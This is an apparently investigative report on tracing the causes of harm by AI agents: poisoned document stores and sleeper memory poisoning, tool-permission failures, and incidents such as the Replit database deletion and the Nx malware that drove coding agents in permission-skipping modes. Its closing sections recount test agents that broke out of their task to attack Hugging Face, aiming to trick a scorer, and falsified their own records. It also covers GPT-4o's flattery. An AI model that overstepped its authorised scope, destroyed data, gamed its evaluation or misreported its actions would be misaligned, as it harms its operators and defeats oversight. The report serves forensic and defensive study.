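Cui and Liu sorted responses to poisoned stores by whether the model declined to answer, gave an answer that matched no planted text, or gave one that matched planted text. Only the last is a traceable error. The table shows results for three of their six models, averaged over five attacks. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, and MS MARCO consists of Bing searches.

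| Model | Questions | No answer | Untraceable answer | Traceable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Natural Questions | under 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | MS MARCO | 2% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 40% | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MS MARCO | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | Natural Questions | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini | MS MARCO | 93% | 2% | 5% |

When GPT-5-mini declined to answer, a tracing method had no wrong answer to start from. A company using such a model might have a badly corrupted store and notice only that its assistant is unhelpful.

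These results also weaken the prediction that the harm survives a change of model. Suppose the company replaces the payments model with a more cautious one, which asks an employee about the change of bank instead of paying. The company might conclude that the old model was at fault, although the false note is still in the record and could mislead the next model. If the harm continues after the change, that is good evidence against a fault in the weights, but if it stops, the cause could still be either the old model's weights or the corrupted record.

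### Memories that wait for the right question

An agent with saved memory writes part of its own store, so an attacker may not need access to it. Earlier attacks assumed access. According to *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), AgentPoison (2024) showed that planted entries in an agent's memory or document store can produce backdoor behaviour. This behaviour depends on the agent retrieving those entries, so the model's weights can be clean. An investigator who saw only the behaviour could easily suspect a backdoored fine-tune, but restoring the store would remove the fault and replacing the model might not.

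Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attacker who can't read or write the assistant's memory and controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to process. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning. It works only if the assistant saves a false memory about the user, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it.

How often assistants saved the memory varied greatly. When models controlled their own memory, they saved between 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 97% (GPT-5.4) of the false memories that were meant to affect an agent's actions. To measure the later steps separately, the researchers then put false memories into a store among harmless ones and began new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory and half were not. The ranges cover six models:

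| What the researchers measured | Related request | Unrelated request |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of a memory about actions | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Use of that memory after retrieval | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Retrieval of a memory about preferences or beliefs | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Use of that memory after retrieval | 42–85% | 0–6% |

For memories about actions, the whole attack worked in 3% to 66% of tests with related requests and in at most 5% of tests with unrelated ones. In these tests, a separate program chose which memories to retrieve. Some assistants instead put every saved memory into the context. Retrieval then wouldn't depend on the request, but whether the assistant used a memory still might.

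An investigator therefore has to replay a closely related task. A false memory about one supplier may have no effect while the agent pays twenty others, so a test on those twenty would wrongly rule out the memory as the cause. Harm that occurs only with that supplier could also suggest a backdoor triggered by the supplier's name. To tell the two apart, the investigator can run the same task with the memory store empty, then with only the suspect memory in it.

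Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks on public web versions of the assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Because these attacks were chosen for having already worked, these results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't show how often a typical attempt would succeed.

### Ranking the suspect memories

MemAudit, the tool that Tan and colleagues built, starts from harmful events and ranks the memories that may have caused them. It gives each memory $m$ two scores. The influence score measures how much less harmful the output becomes when the agent runs again without that memory:

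$$\mathrm{CMIS}(m)=h(q^*,y^*)-h\big(q^*,\,f(q^*,R(q^*,M\setminus\{m\}))\big)$$

Here $q^*$ is the request that led to the harm, $y^*$ is the harmful output, $M$ is the memory store, $R$ retrieves memories, $f$ is the agent and $h$ is a measure of harm. The anomaly score measures how strongly the memory conflicts with others on the same subject:

$$\mathrm{CAS}(m)=\sum_{m_j\in N(m)}w(m,m_j)\,\mathrm{sim}(m,m_j)$$

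Here, $N(m)$ is the set of neighbouring memories, $\mathrm{sim}$ is their similarity in meaning, and $w$ is high when two memories contradict each other. MemAudit puts both scores on a common scale and combines them, weighting influence at 0.6 and anomaly at 0.4. It examines every harmful event before deleting anything, so that an early deletion can't distort later scores.

Tan and colleagues tested the tool against MINJA, an attack that plants malicious records through ordinary conversations with the agent. With GPT-4o, removing the top-ranked memories cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% on question answering and from 83.3% to 0% on a reasoning agent called RAP. The worst result was with a DeepSeek model on question answering, where the rate fell from 70% to 10%. Deleting the same number of memories at random made little difference, so the improvement came from the ranking.

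Poisoned records made up 15% or 20% of the memories in these tests, and all of them came from one kind of attack. The researchers report that the method reaches a limit when a large share of the records is poisoned. One likely reason is that the influence score is a form of leave-one-out scoring, which fails when any of several records would cause the harm on its own.

A legitimate change could also get a high anomaly score. When a supplier really does move to a new bank, the first record of the new account contradicts every earlier one. An investigator should therefore treat a high score as a reason to check the record with the supplier.

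### The GPT-Researcher case

Finding the false text doesn't show how it got into the system. Cai and colleagues' tool, Origin, looks for the function call that first brought it in. Their main example is the false research report from GPT-Researcher, an application that had used both web pages and a knowledge base for the task. The user complained about that report, but other tasks had gone well.

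The analyst had already used the log to rule out altered web pages and fabrication by the model, which left a poisoned knowledge base. Cai and colleagues don't explain how the analyst did this. A list of links shows which pages the application visited but not what they contained, so another investigator would want saved copies before ruling out altered pages.

The analyst then had to find the responsible call in the program. This was hard because the log recorded only broad steps, such as planning the research, and not the many function calls the program makes to carry out each step. An automatic analysis of the source code found 1,895 calls that might have brought in outside content. The analyst matched lines in the log to the code that printed them and excluded calls that couldn't have led to the recorded steps, which left 1,518.

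Checking those by hand would have taken hours. The responsible call was `loader.load()`, which could refer to loading almost anything. The analyst had to trace where `loader` came from, look at several classes of file reader and consider the name of the surrounding function to learn that the call read from the knowledge base.

Origin sorts the program's functions by what they do for the agent: receiving input, planning and acting, recalling stored information, or assembling the prompt. It infers these roles from labels the developers supply for a small share of functions, 41 of 607 in this case. The analyst could then ask how data might flow from stored information into the prompt, and from there into an action.

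The first query returned 135 functions. The harmful output was a PDF report, so the analyst looked among the actions for the function that writes PDFs. Only eight functions were in the group that recalls information, and three of those looked relevant. The user kept the knowledge base on a local disk, so the analyst chose the function that loads local files. A second query, from that function to the PDF writer, returned four possible paths. The one that matched the incident began at `loader.load()`.

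The investigation narrowed the search to a single call but could not identify the poisoned file, because GPT-Researcher had not logged which file the call loaded. The result was advice to the developers on where to add a line of logging. To find the file, an investigator could use RAGForensics on the knowledge base.

### Eight incidents, and the agents left out

Cai and colleagues applied Origin to eight incidents in five applications: GPT-Researcher, the assistant Quivr, and the coding tools aider, MetaGPT and SWE-agent. In every incident, the analyst narrowed the candidates to one call, and it was the right one. Five incidents took two queries each, and the other three took four each. The first query in each incident cut the data flow the analyst had to inspect by 64% to 94%.

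For comparison, the researchers gave three existing code-analysis tools the cause of each incident, so the tools only had to confirm that data could flow from it to the harm. Two failed in all eight incidents, and the third succeeded in one.

Eight out of eight is encouraging, but the researchers tested their own tool on few attacks. A tool that worked in only 70% of such cases would still get all eight right about 6% of the time.

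The three incidents that took four queries were all in Quivr, and in each the corruption happened before the harmful conversation. In one, a user added a web page to a knowledge base without knowing that an attacker had compromised the site, and got manipulated answers days later. The analyst traced the answer to the knowledge base, then traced the content written there to the call that fetched the page. The analyst could connect the two because the log recorded that both operations used the same knowledge base.

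Origin needs program code that fixes the order of the steps, so it leaves out agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses a tool at each step. For these agents, the source code alone can't show which tool brought in the bad content. Origin would probably leave out the payments agent for the same reason. SWE-agent also runs in a loop, but its malicious content arrived before the loop began and did its harm after the loop ended, so Origin could still follow the data.

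Origin also excludes ordinary software attacks, compromised suppliers, insiders and social engineering. If a dishonest employee edited the supplier's record directly in the database, Origin could at most identify the call that later read the altered record.

### Dating the corruption

A corrupted entry can have caused the harm only if it was in the store before the agent read it, and the agent read it before the first harmful action. Several records can establish this order:

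| Record | What it can date | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document versions | When the false text first appeared, and which account made the edit | Whether the agent ever retrieved that version |
| Ingestion records | When the system copied a document into the store, and from where | Whether the document was already false at its source |
| Retrieval rankings | Which passages each search returned, and in what order | Whether the passages affected the action |
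| Memory-write logs | Which conversation created a memory, and what the agent was reading then | Whether the user had asked for it |

The investigator can also use dated copies of the store to test the cause. They connect the agent to a dummy bank and replay the payment with the store as it stood that morning, then with a copy from a month earlier. If only the later copy leads to the wrong account, something that changed during the month is responsible. They can then narrow down the changes by testing half of them at a time, as in a checkpoint search. If one entry alone causes the error, about ten rounds are enough to find it among 1,000 changed entries.

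### Rebuilding the index

A company that suspects its store has been corrupted may rebuild the index that the retriever searches. This can destroy evidence even if every document survives, because the new index may split documents into different passages, rank them differently and give every entry the same new date. Tan and colleagues note that an investigator can reconstruct an unlogged retrieval by running the same retrieval method again, but this assumes that the method and the store haven't changed.

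Rebuilding can also stop the harm without removing its cause. If the false note drops from third place to twelfth and the agent reads only the top five passages, the payments will be correct until a differently worded request brings the note back into the top five. Cui and Liu warn that even blanking out a few words can change the rankings, and that their results may not hold after re-indexing. The investigator should test the suspect text with the rest of the recorded context unchanged before repairing the store, and then run the search again to check that the repair works.

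### An honest document that is out of date

Suppose the agent found a genuine letter from 2019 in which the supplier announced a move to a new bank. The supplier has since changed banks again, but nobody removed the letter. The agent reads it, changes the supplier's record to match and pays the old account. This would produce the same four steps as in the payments log, and the account might be unfamiliar only because nobody at the company had used it for years.

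The tracing methods would probably identify the letter, correctly, as the cause of the payment, but they can't show that anybody planted it. RAGForensics tells its judge to ignore whether the text is correct, and blanking out the account number would stop the wrong payment whether the letter was honest or forged.

The document's history is more useful here. An outdated letter should match old invoices and payments that reached the supplier, because it was true when somebody filed it. The date on a forged letter may not fit the day it entered the store. The company can also ask the supplier whether it ever held the account.

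## The case for a tool-permission failure

This explanation puts the fault in the tool permissions, the rules and credentials that decide which actions an agent can carry out. The harness let the payments agent change a supplier's bank details and pay the new account without anyone's approval. The model may have obeyed a hostile email, had a backdoor or confused two suppliers, and the company would have lost the money in each case.

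If that is right, the company could replace the model, clean the mailbox and restore the document store, and the next bad proposal would still go through. A properly configured check should refuse the recorded payment order no matter which model wrote it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for their own ends. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates this with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare let it write to any file in its home directory, which held the billing file. A customer who had no right to change the billing file named it as the debugging output file, and the compiler, which did have permission, overwrote it.

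Hardy asks who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but in his view it became wrong when Tymshare added the extra permission. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but could not specify which it was using for a given file. His solution was the "capability", which both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would then have needed a capability from the customer to write the debugging output, and the customer had none for the billing file.

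The payments agent is in a similar position because it holds the company's authority and reads text from strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the hostile request now arrives as content in an email or document, and that the program deciding how to handle it is probabilistic. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices. The agent reads an email that requests a payment and passes the request to a second agent, but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and nothing to show that the order came from an email. A valid credential in a bank's log is therefore poor evidence of who wanted the payment made.

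*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a condition that an investigator can check. If $\mathbf{R}$ is the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource, the agent is a confused deputy when

$$(s_{user},s_{target})\notin \mathbf{R}\quad\text{but}\quad(s_{agent},s_{target})\in \mathbf{R}$$

In other words, the agent accesses something for a user that the user couldn't access directly, such as a list of everyone's salaries. In the payments case, the investigator would check whether the employee who asked for the invoices to be settled had the right to change bank details. If not, the condition holds even without an attacker. If so, the condition fails, although an outsider may still have exploited the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) covers that possibility with a different definition, in which injected content manipulates an authorised agent into serving an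 attacker's goal.

### Four kinds of permission failure

An agent has excessive scope when it can do more than its task requires. The payments agent had to pay suppliers but arguably didn't need to edit their bank details. Help Net Security describes a rule of thumb from Meta based on Simon Willison's three warning signs: private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. Under this rule, an agent working without human approval should have at most two of them. The payments agent had all three.

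Shared or stale credentials make it hard to tell who acted. If the agent and an old accounting program use the same login, the bank's log can't show which of them made a payment. *Delegation Without Trust* lists credential theft separately from the confused deputy, because a thief can use a stolen credential without involving the agent. The investigator should try to match every order the bank received with a call in the agent's log. An order with no matching call probably came from somewhere else.

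A missing approval step is the most obvious fault in the payments case, but approval helps only if the approver notices the problem. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* reports Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% stopped it. The share who stopped it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

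The wording of the request may matter too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that a request describe the action's external effect instead of repeating the model's plan. An employee who reads "Send 48,000 euros to an account this supplier has never used" is more likely to spot the fraud than one who reads "Continue with the invoices?"

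Some checks also depend on the model they are supposed to control. The simplest example is a written instruction, which the model can disregard. Help Net Security describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool that let the agent's own output redefine the boundary of its sandbox, the restricted area in which it runs. The payments company could have made a similar mistake. If its harness compared each payment with the bank details on file, the transfer would have passed, because the agent had just changed those details.

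### A fixed check outside the model

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) separates two decisions that developers often confuse: which tools an agent has, and whether it may make a particular call with particular values. He examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three toolkits for building agents. By default, all three restricted the choice of tools, but none had a fixed check on the values in each call. A well-formed request to pay a stranger would go through unless the developer had added a check or the payment service refused it.

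Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, refuses a call unless it passes every rule. The tool being called must be on a list, restricted values such as account numbers must be on an approved list, and the amount must be within a limit. Some calls also need a key that prevents accidental repeats. When Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain and ScopeGate the same prepared call, which changed a payout account to an attacker's, LangChain carried it out and ScopeGate refused it. In a simulated payment service, two models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials after reading text modelled on business email fraud, and ScopeGate refused every attempt.

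Such a check refuses any payment to an unapproved account, whether an email, a backdoor or something else prompted it. An investigator can therefore establish that a check would have stopped the payment before finding out which of the other causes was at work. The test is also simpler than replaying the model, because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. Submitting the recorded order once is enough, whereas the tests of the supplier's email needed dozens of runs.

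Fixed checks can have bugs. For example, an early version of ScopeGate approved payments whose amount was not a number. The approved list also has to come from outside the model, so someone at the company must confirm each supplier's new account. A fraudster who deceives that person can still get paid.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a permission check cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe if the check ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends. If the payments agent may email all its suppliers, a rule about recipients won't stop it from sending one supplier another's prices. The case for a permission failure is therefore stronger when the agent pays an unknown account than when it leaks data through a permitted channel.

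### Why this payment and not the others

The agent had the same permissions on every earlier morning, when it paid the right accounts. They can't explain what was different about this payment. The objection is easier to see if the probability of harm is split in two:

$$\Pr[\text{harm}]=\Pr[\text{proposal}]\times\Pr[\text{execution}\mid\text{proposal}]$$

Permissions mainly affect the last term. Suppose the agent normally proposes a wrong payment one time in 10,000, and a hostile email raises that to nine times in ten. The loss is then 9,000 times as likely, with no change in permissions.

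Broad permissions also don't help the investigator choose between the other causes, because they are equally compatible with an injected email, a backdoor and a corrupted record. They are more useful for explaining the size of the loss, since a daily limit of 5,000 euros would have made it much smaller without making the agent any less likely to choose the wrong account.

Even so, the permission was a but-for cause. If the agent can't execute actions involving unapproved accounts, no harm can come through such an account, whatever the model proposes. The permission is also the easiest cause for the company to remove. The company can't control what strangers write in emails and may have no access to the training data, but it can change the agent's permissions the same day.

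That is a good reason to repair the permissions first, but it doesn't show what made the agent act. The but-for test is too easy to pass if the investigator can imagine any change, since the company also wouldn't have lost the money if it had never given the agent a mailbox. The investigator should name a particular check and show that it would have blocked this payment and allowed ordinary ones. If the check is an approval step, they also need evidence that the approver would have rejected the payment. If the company's approvers were no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, the missing step probably made no difference. A finance clerk who has to phone the supplier about every new account is a much more convincing safeguard.

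### The policy in force at the time

Permission records are firmer evidence than a theory about a model's reasoning, because an investigator can read a setting directly. However, the investigator needs the setting as it stood at the time of the payment. Somebody may have tightened it afterwards, so a screenshot taken during the investigation proves little. The investigator should obtain the policy's change history, along with the scope and expiry date of the token, the credential that the agent presented to the bank. The approval record should include what the approver saw, as well as the approver's name and the time of approval.

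The next step is to compare the action with the company's written policy:

| Written policy | Technical controls | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed the action | Allowed it | Whether the policy was too generous, and what prompted the agent |
| Did not cover the action | Allowed it | Whether anybody chose the setting or it was a default |
| Forbade the action | Allowed it | Why nothing enforced the policy |
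| Forbade the action | Should have blocked it | A flaw in the check, a stolen credential or a recent change of settings |

Responsibility depends partly on what the company had authorised. If its policy allowed the agent to change bank details based on an email alone, the agent did what the company had authorised. If the policy required a phone call first, the system let the agent make a payment the company had not authorised, and the investigator should find out who was supposed to enforce the rule.

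### The Replit database

Public accounts of the Replit deletion are fairly clear about permissions. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data because Replit used one database for testing and the live application, which SaaStr hadn't realised. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything, but Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, so the agent could still make changes.

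Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this "should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically. Its customer, SaaStr, could not have made that change, so only Replit could have removed the permission.

The agent's reasons are much less certain. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. @IT reports instead that the agent concluded that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix. Both could be true, but the agent's own explanations are weak evidence. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then did. NDTV quotes Masad promising a post-mortem to determine exactly what had happened.

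In the rebuild by Wang, Alam and colleagues, the agents wiped live data only when the tests shared its database. About half of the runs with a shared database did no damage, so access alone doesn't explain why an agent deletes a database. According to Help Net Security, OWASP concluded that the Replit case had no attacker, but that an attacker could have exploited the same permissions with an injected prompt.

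### The Nx packages

Nx is a set of tools for building software. On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of its packages on npm, a public package registry, where they stayed for four hours. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), Nx's own post-mortem, traces the attack to an automated check on proposed code changes. The attacker put commands in the title of a proposed change, and the check ran them. This gave the attacker a token that could alter the repository, which the attacker then used to get the separate token Nx published packages with.

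Part of the problem was that the check's token had excessive scope. It could write to the repository because Nx still had GitHub's original default setting. GitHub made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new repositories, so an investigator who relied on the current default would have got the permission wrong. Nx also didn't require manual approval for publishing, but has since introduced it.

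The investigators had one very useful permission record, the package signatures. The malicious packages lacked the signatures that Nx's normal release process adds, so Nx knew somebody had published them by another route and worked backwards from the stolen publishing token. The attacker had deleted branches and records of automated runs but couldn't make the packages look like normal releases.

Coding agents were involved only after a developer had installed a malicious package. The malware searched the developer's computer for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started them in modes that skip permission requests, and prompted them to list files that might contain secrets. This resembles a confused deputy, but the malware was already running on the developer's account and could read many of the same files itself. It took passwords and tokens without using the agents.

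Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the agents added little to the harm. The attack exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 that were verified. The agents stole data in fewer than a quarter of the cases that Wiz studied, and the roughly 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. Most of the losses, though not all, would have happened without the agents.

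Wiz's figures also allow a rough comparison between a model's judgement and a fixed limit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the malware's requests, and a default rule that confined Gemini to its working folder stopped almost a quarter of Gemini's. But refusals became more common when the attacker described the task as penetration testing, while the folder rule doesn't depend on a request's wording.

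### The AWS outage and Kiro

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, failed after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, although they normally would.

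In a published reply, Amazon attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the disruption extremely limited because it affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". AWS later required peer review for access to live systems.

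The two accounts are compatible on the central facts. An agent chose a destructive action, and an engineer's excessive permissions let it go through. The Financial Times emphasised the agent's choice and Amazon emphasised the permissions, but the outage probably would not have happened without both. The sources also had different interests. Amazon sells Kiro, while some of the employees who spoke anonymously doubted the company's push to use such tools. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

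Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The permission would also have let a person with the same role delete the environment, but that doesn't mean a person would have done so. If engineers with that role almost never respond to a fault by deleting a live environment, and Kiro sometimes does, the choice of tool also contributed. Amazon told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but the two accounts don't give the rates needed to settle the question. Neither account explains how the engineer came to have the wrong role, which the change history of the access policy should show.

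A similar dispute arose in Sweden over who or what deleted the finished edit of a television series. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats a newspaper's claim that an AI agent with access to the production server deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both accounts could be true if a person gave an agent too much access, but TV4 has kept the details private.

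## The case for no attacker at all

In the payments case, the agent could have sent 48,000 euros to the wrong account even if the contractor trained the model honestly and the emails and records were genuine. Every investigation should consider this explanation, because an agent can do by itself almost anything that an attacker could make it do.

There are several ways this could happen:

| What went wrong | In the payments case | Evidence that would support it |
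|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The agent confused two suppliers and used the wrong one's account | The account belongs to another supplier, and replays sometimes repeat the mistake |
| Ambiguous task | The request didn't cover invoices whose bank details differ from the record | A clearer request stops the wrong payments |
| Training side effect | Training rewarded the model for every invoice it closed, so it learned to change whatever was in the way | The model takes similar shortcuts elsewhere, and the habit grew during training |
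| Over-zealous pursuit of a goal | The agent put settling the invoices above a rule against editing bank details | Its reasoning mentions the rule, and it breaks the rule more often when the permitted route is blocked |

If there was no attacker, the harm should recur under the same ordinary conditions, with emails, records and training data that the investigator has checked. It should also benefit nobody in particular. An agent that confuses suppliers will sometimes pay one honest company instead of another, but it is unlikely to pick an account that somebody opened the week before and emptied the afternoon the payment arrived.

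### Why an empty search proves little

An investigator who finds no hostile email, false record or trigger may be tempted to conclude that the agent simply made a mistake. How much the empty search is worth depends on how likely it was to find an attack. If $p$ is the probability of an attack before the search, and $d$ is the chance that the search would have found one, the probability that there was no attacker is

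$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p)+p(1-d)}$$

If an attack and an accident seemed equally likely at first ($p = 0.5$), a search that would find 95% of attacks but finds nothing raises the probability of an accident to about 95%. If the company has deleted the mailbox and the search would find only 10% of attacks, finding nothing raises it to just 53%. A clean backdoor scan may not raise it much either, because the scanners are unreliable.

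The investigator needs positive evidence for an accident, as for any other cause. The best evidence is a replay in which the agent repeats the mistake with trusted components, but no longer makes it when the investigator clarifies the task or removes the obstacle.

### GPT-4o's flattery

Even a developer with full access to a model can struggle to say which part of the model's training caused a fault. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

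In a follow-up post that May, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have caused the model's flattery, partly by weakening the main reward signal that had kept it in check.

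OpenAI had the weights, the data and the staff who had made the changes, but it still wrote only that the changes "may" have contributed to the fault. To separate the effects of three changes properly, it would have to train and test eight versions of the model, one for each combination. The model had done well in tests before release, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The harm here was bad conversation, but an agent with the same kind of fault could take harmful actions.

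### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face found an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that had reached internal datasets and several credentials. A criminal could have been running such a system. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and has since described their actions as unintended.

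OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. Most of the agents later involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

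Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to obtain the flag. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks discovered that it could leave messages in a software repository that all the agents used, and asked the others for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They used credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, then moved deeper into Hugging Face's systems until the company shut them out on 13 July.

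### Three reconstructions of the same week

Hugging Face had to investigate from the outside, without knowing whose agents they were. According to its account, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on an external server that the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform logs. It used an open model, GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the encrypted material. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, dates 7,677 of the actions to 11 July, the day METR found that activity on the message board peaked.

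OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know it needed to look at them. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. Two days later, an alert about its own systems led it to investigate, and it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had seen the same storage account and an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. A match between separate sets of records is much better evidence of responsibility than the style of an attack.

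| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Logs from the agents' outside server and its own platform | Internal logs, transcripts and training runs | About 1,300 transcripts with written reasoning, and the message board |
| Period covered | 9–13 July | April to July | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Time taken | Under two weeks from first notice to full report | About five weeks from disclosure to full report | Six days on site, then writing and revision |
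| Main count | 17,600 actions in 6,280 clusters | 41 production workers on which agents ran code | 1,200 agents on the board, 700 in the attack |
| Main gap | The agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI held | The exact prompts, which it did not publish | The causes in training, which were out of scope |

The counts measure different things, so they don't conflict. METR dates the first theft of files from a Hugging Face server to around 04:40 on 11 July, close to OpenAI's time of 04:38. This agreement is only partial corroboration, because METR worked from OpenAI's transcripts.

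The METR investigation also shows how much can depend on which records an investigator receives. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators discovered only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

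To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They traced 93 to a specific action and six more to a likely author. If the transcripts had covered only 95% of the messages, a result this good would have occurred about 4% of the time.

The same check is useful evidence against an outside attacker. If an outsider had been directing the agents through the message board, many of the messages should have come from someone other than the agents. The check could still miss an outsider who posted only a few messages, and it can't rule out tampering with the model before the test began. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes searching the training data for planted examples.

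### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the incident roughly as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR disagrees that the agents' motive was to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task.

The agents held back the flag because they had wrongly concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting it in the wrong way. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the main reason for the attack was "to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it". OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score without attacking Hugging Face.

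METR's most direct evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new arrivals. An AI classifier read their transcripts and recorded every reason it found for joining:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
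| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures alone don't settle the disagreement, because 89 agents also showed an interest in solutions or earlier attempts. When the classifier was limited to one main motive per agent, it assigned interest in the scorer to about 60% of the agents and interest in solutions or earlier attempts to about 30%. METR adds that the two were often hard to separate, since an agent might want earlier attempts to see how the scorer had judged them.

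METR's explanation is better supported, mainly because the agents could already produce the flags. But the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and the sample includes agents that joined an attack already under way. The agents that started it may have had different reasons. The first one to look for a way into private Hugging Face data had noticed a dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks.

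The transcripts are also evidence against an innocent misunderstanding. ExploitGym's instructions limited the agents to one flaw in one program, and many agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part. A few considered alerting a human, but METR found none that tried. Of the four forms in the first table, this behavior best fits over-zealous pursuit of a goal, possibly as a side effect of training.

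### Alignment or access

OpenAI treats the incident as a failure of security and also of alignment, meaning that the models pursued something other than what OpenAI intended. Its review of the training runs provides some evidence. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and the training process rewarded the copying. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents had also been improvising message boards in training since May.

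This is what we would expect from a training side effect, but it doesn't prove that the rewards caused the attack. OpenAI does not report training a version of the model without those rewards and testing whether it behaved better. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants independent investigators to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

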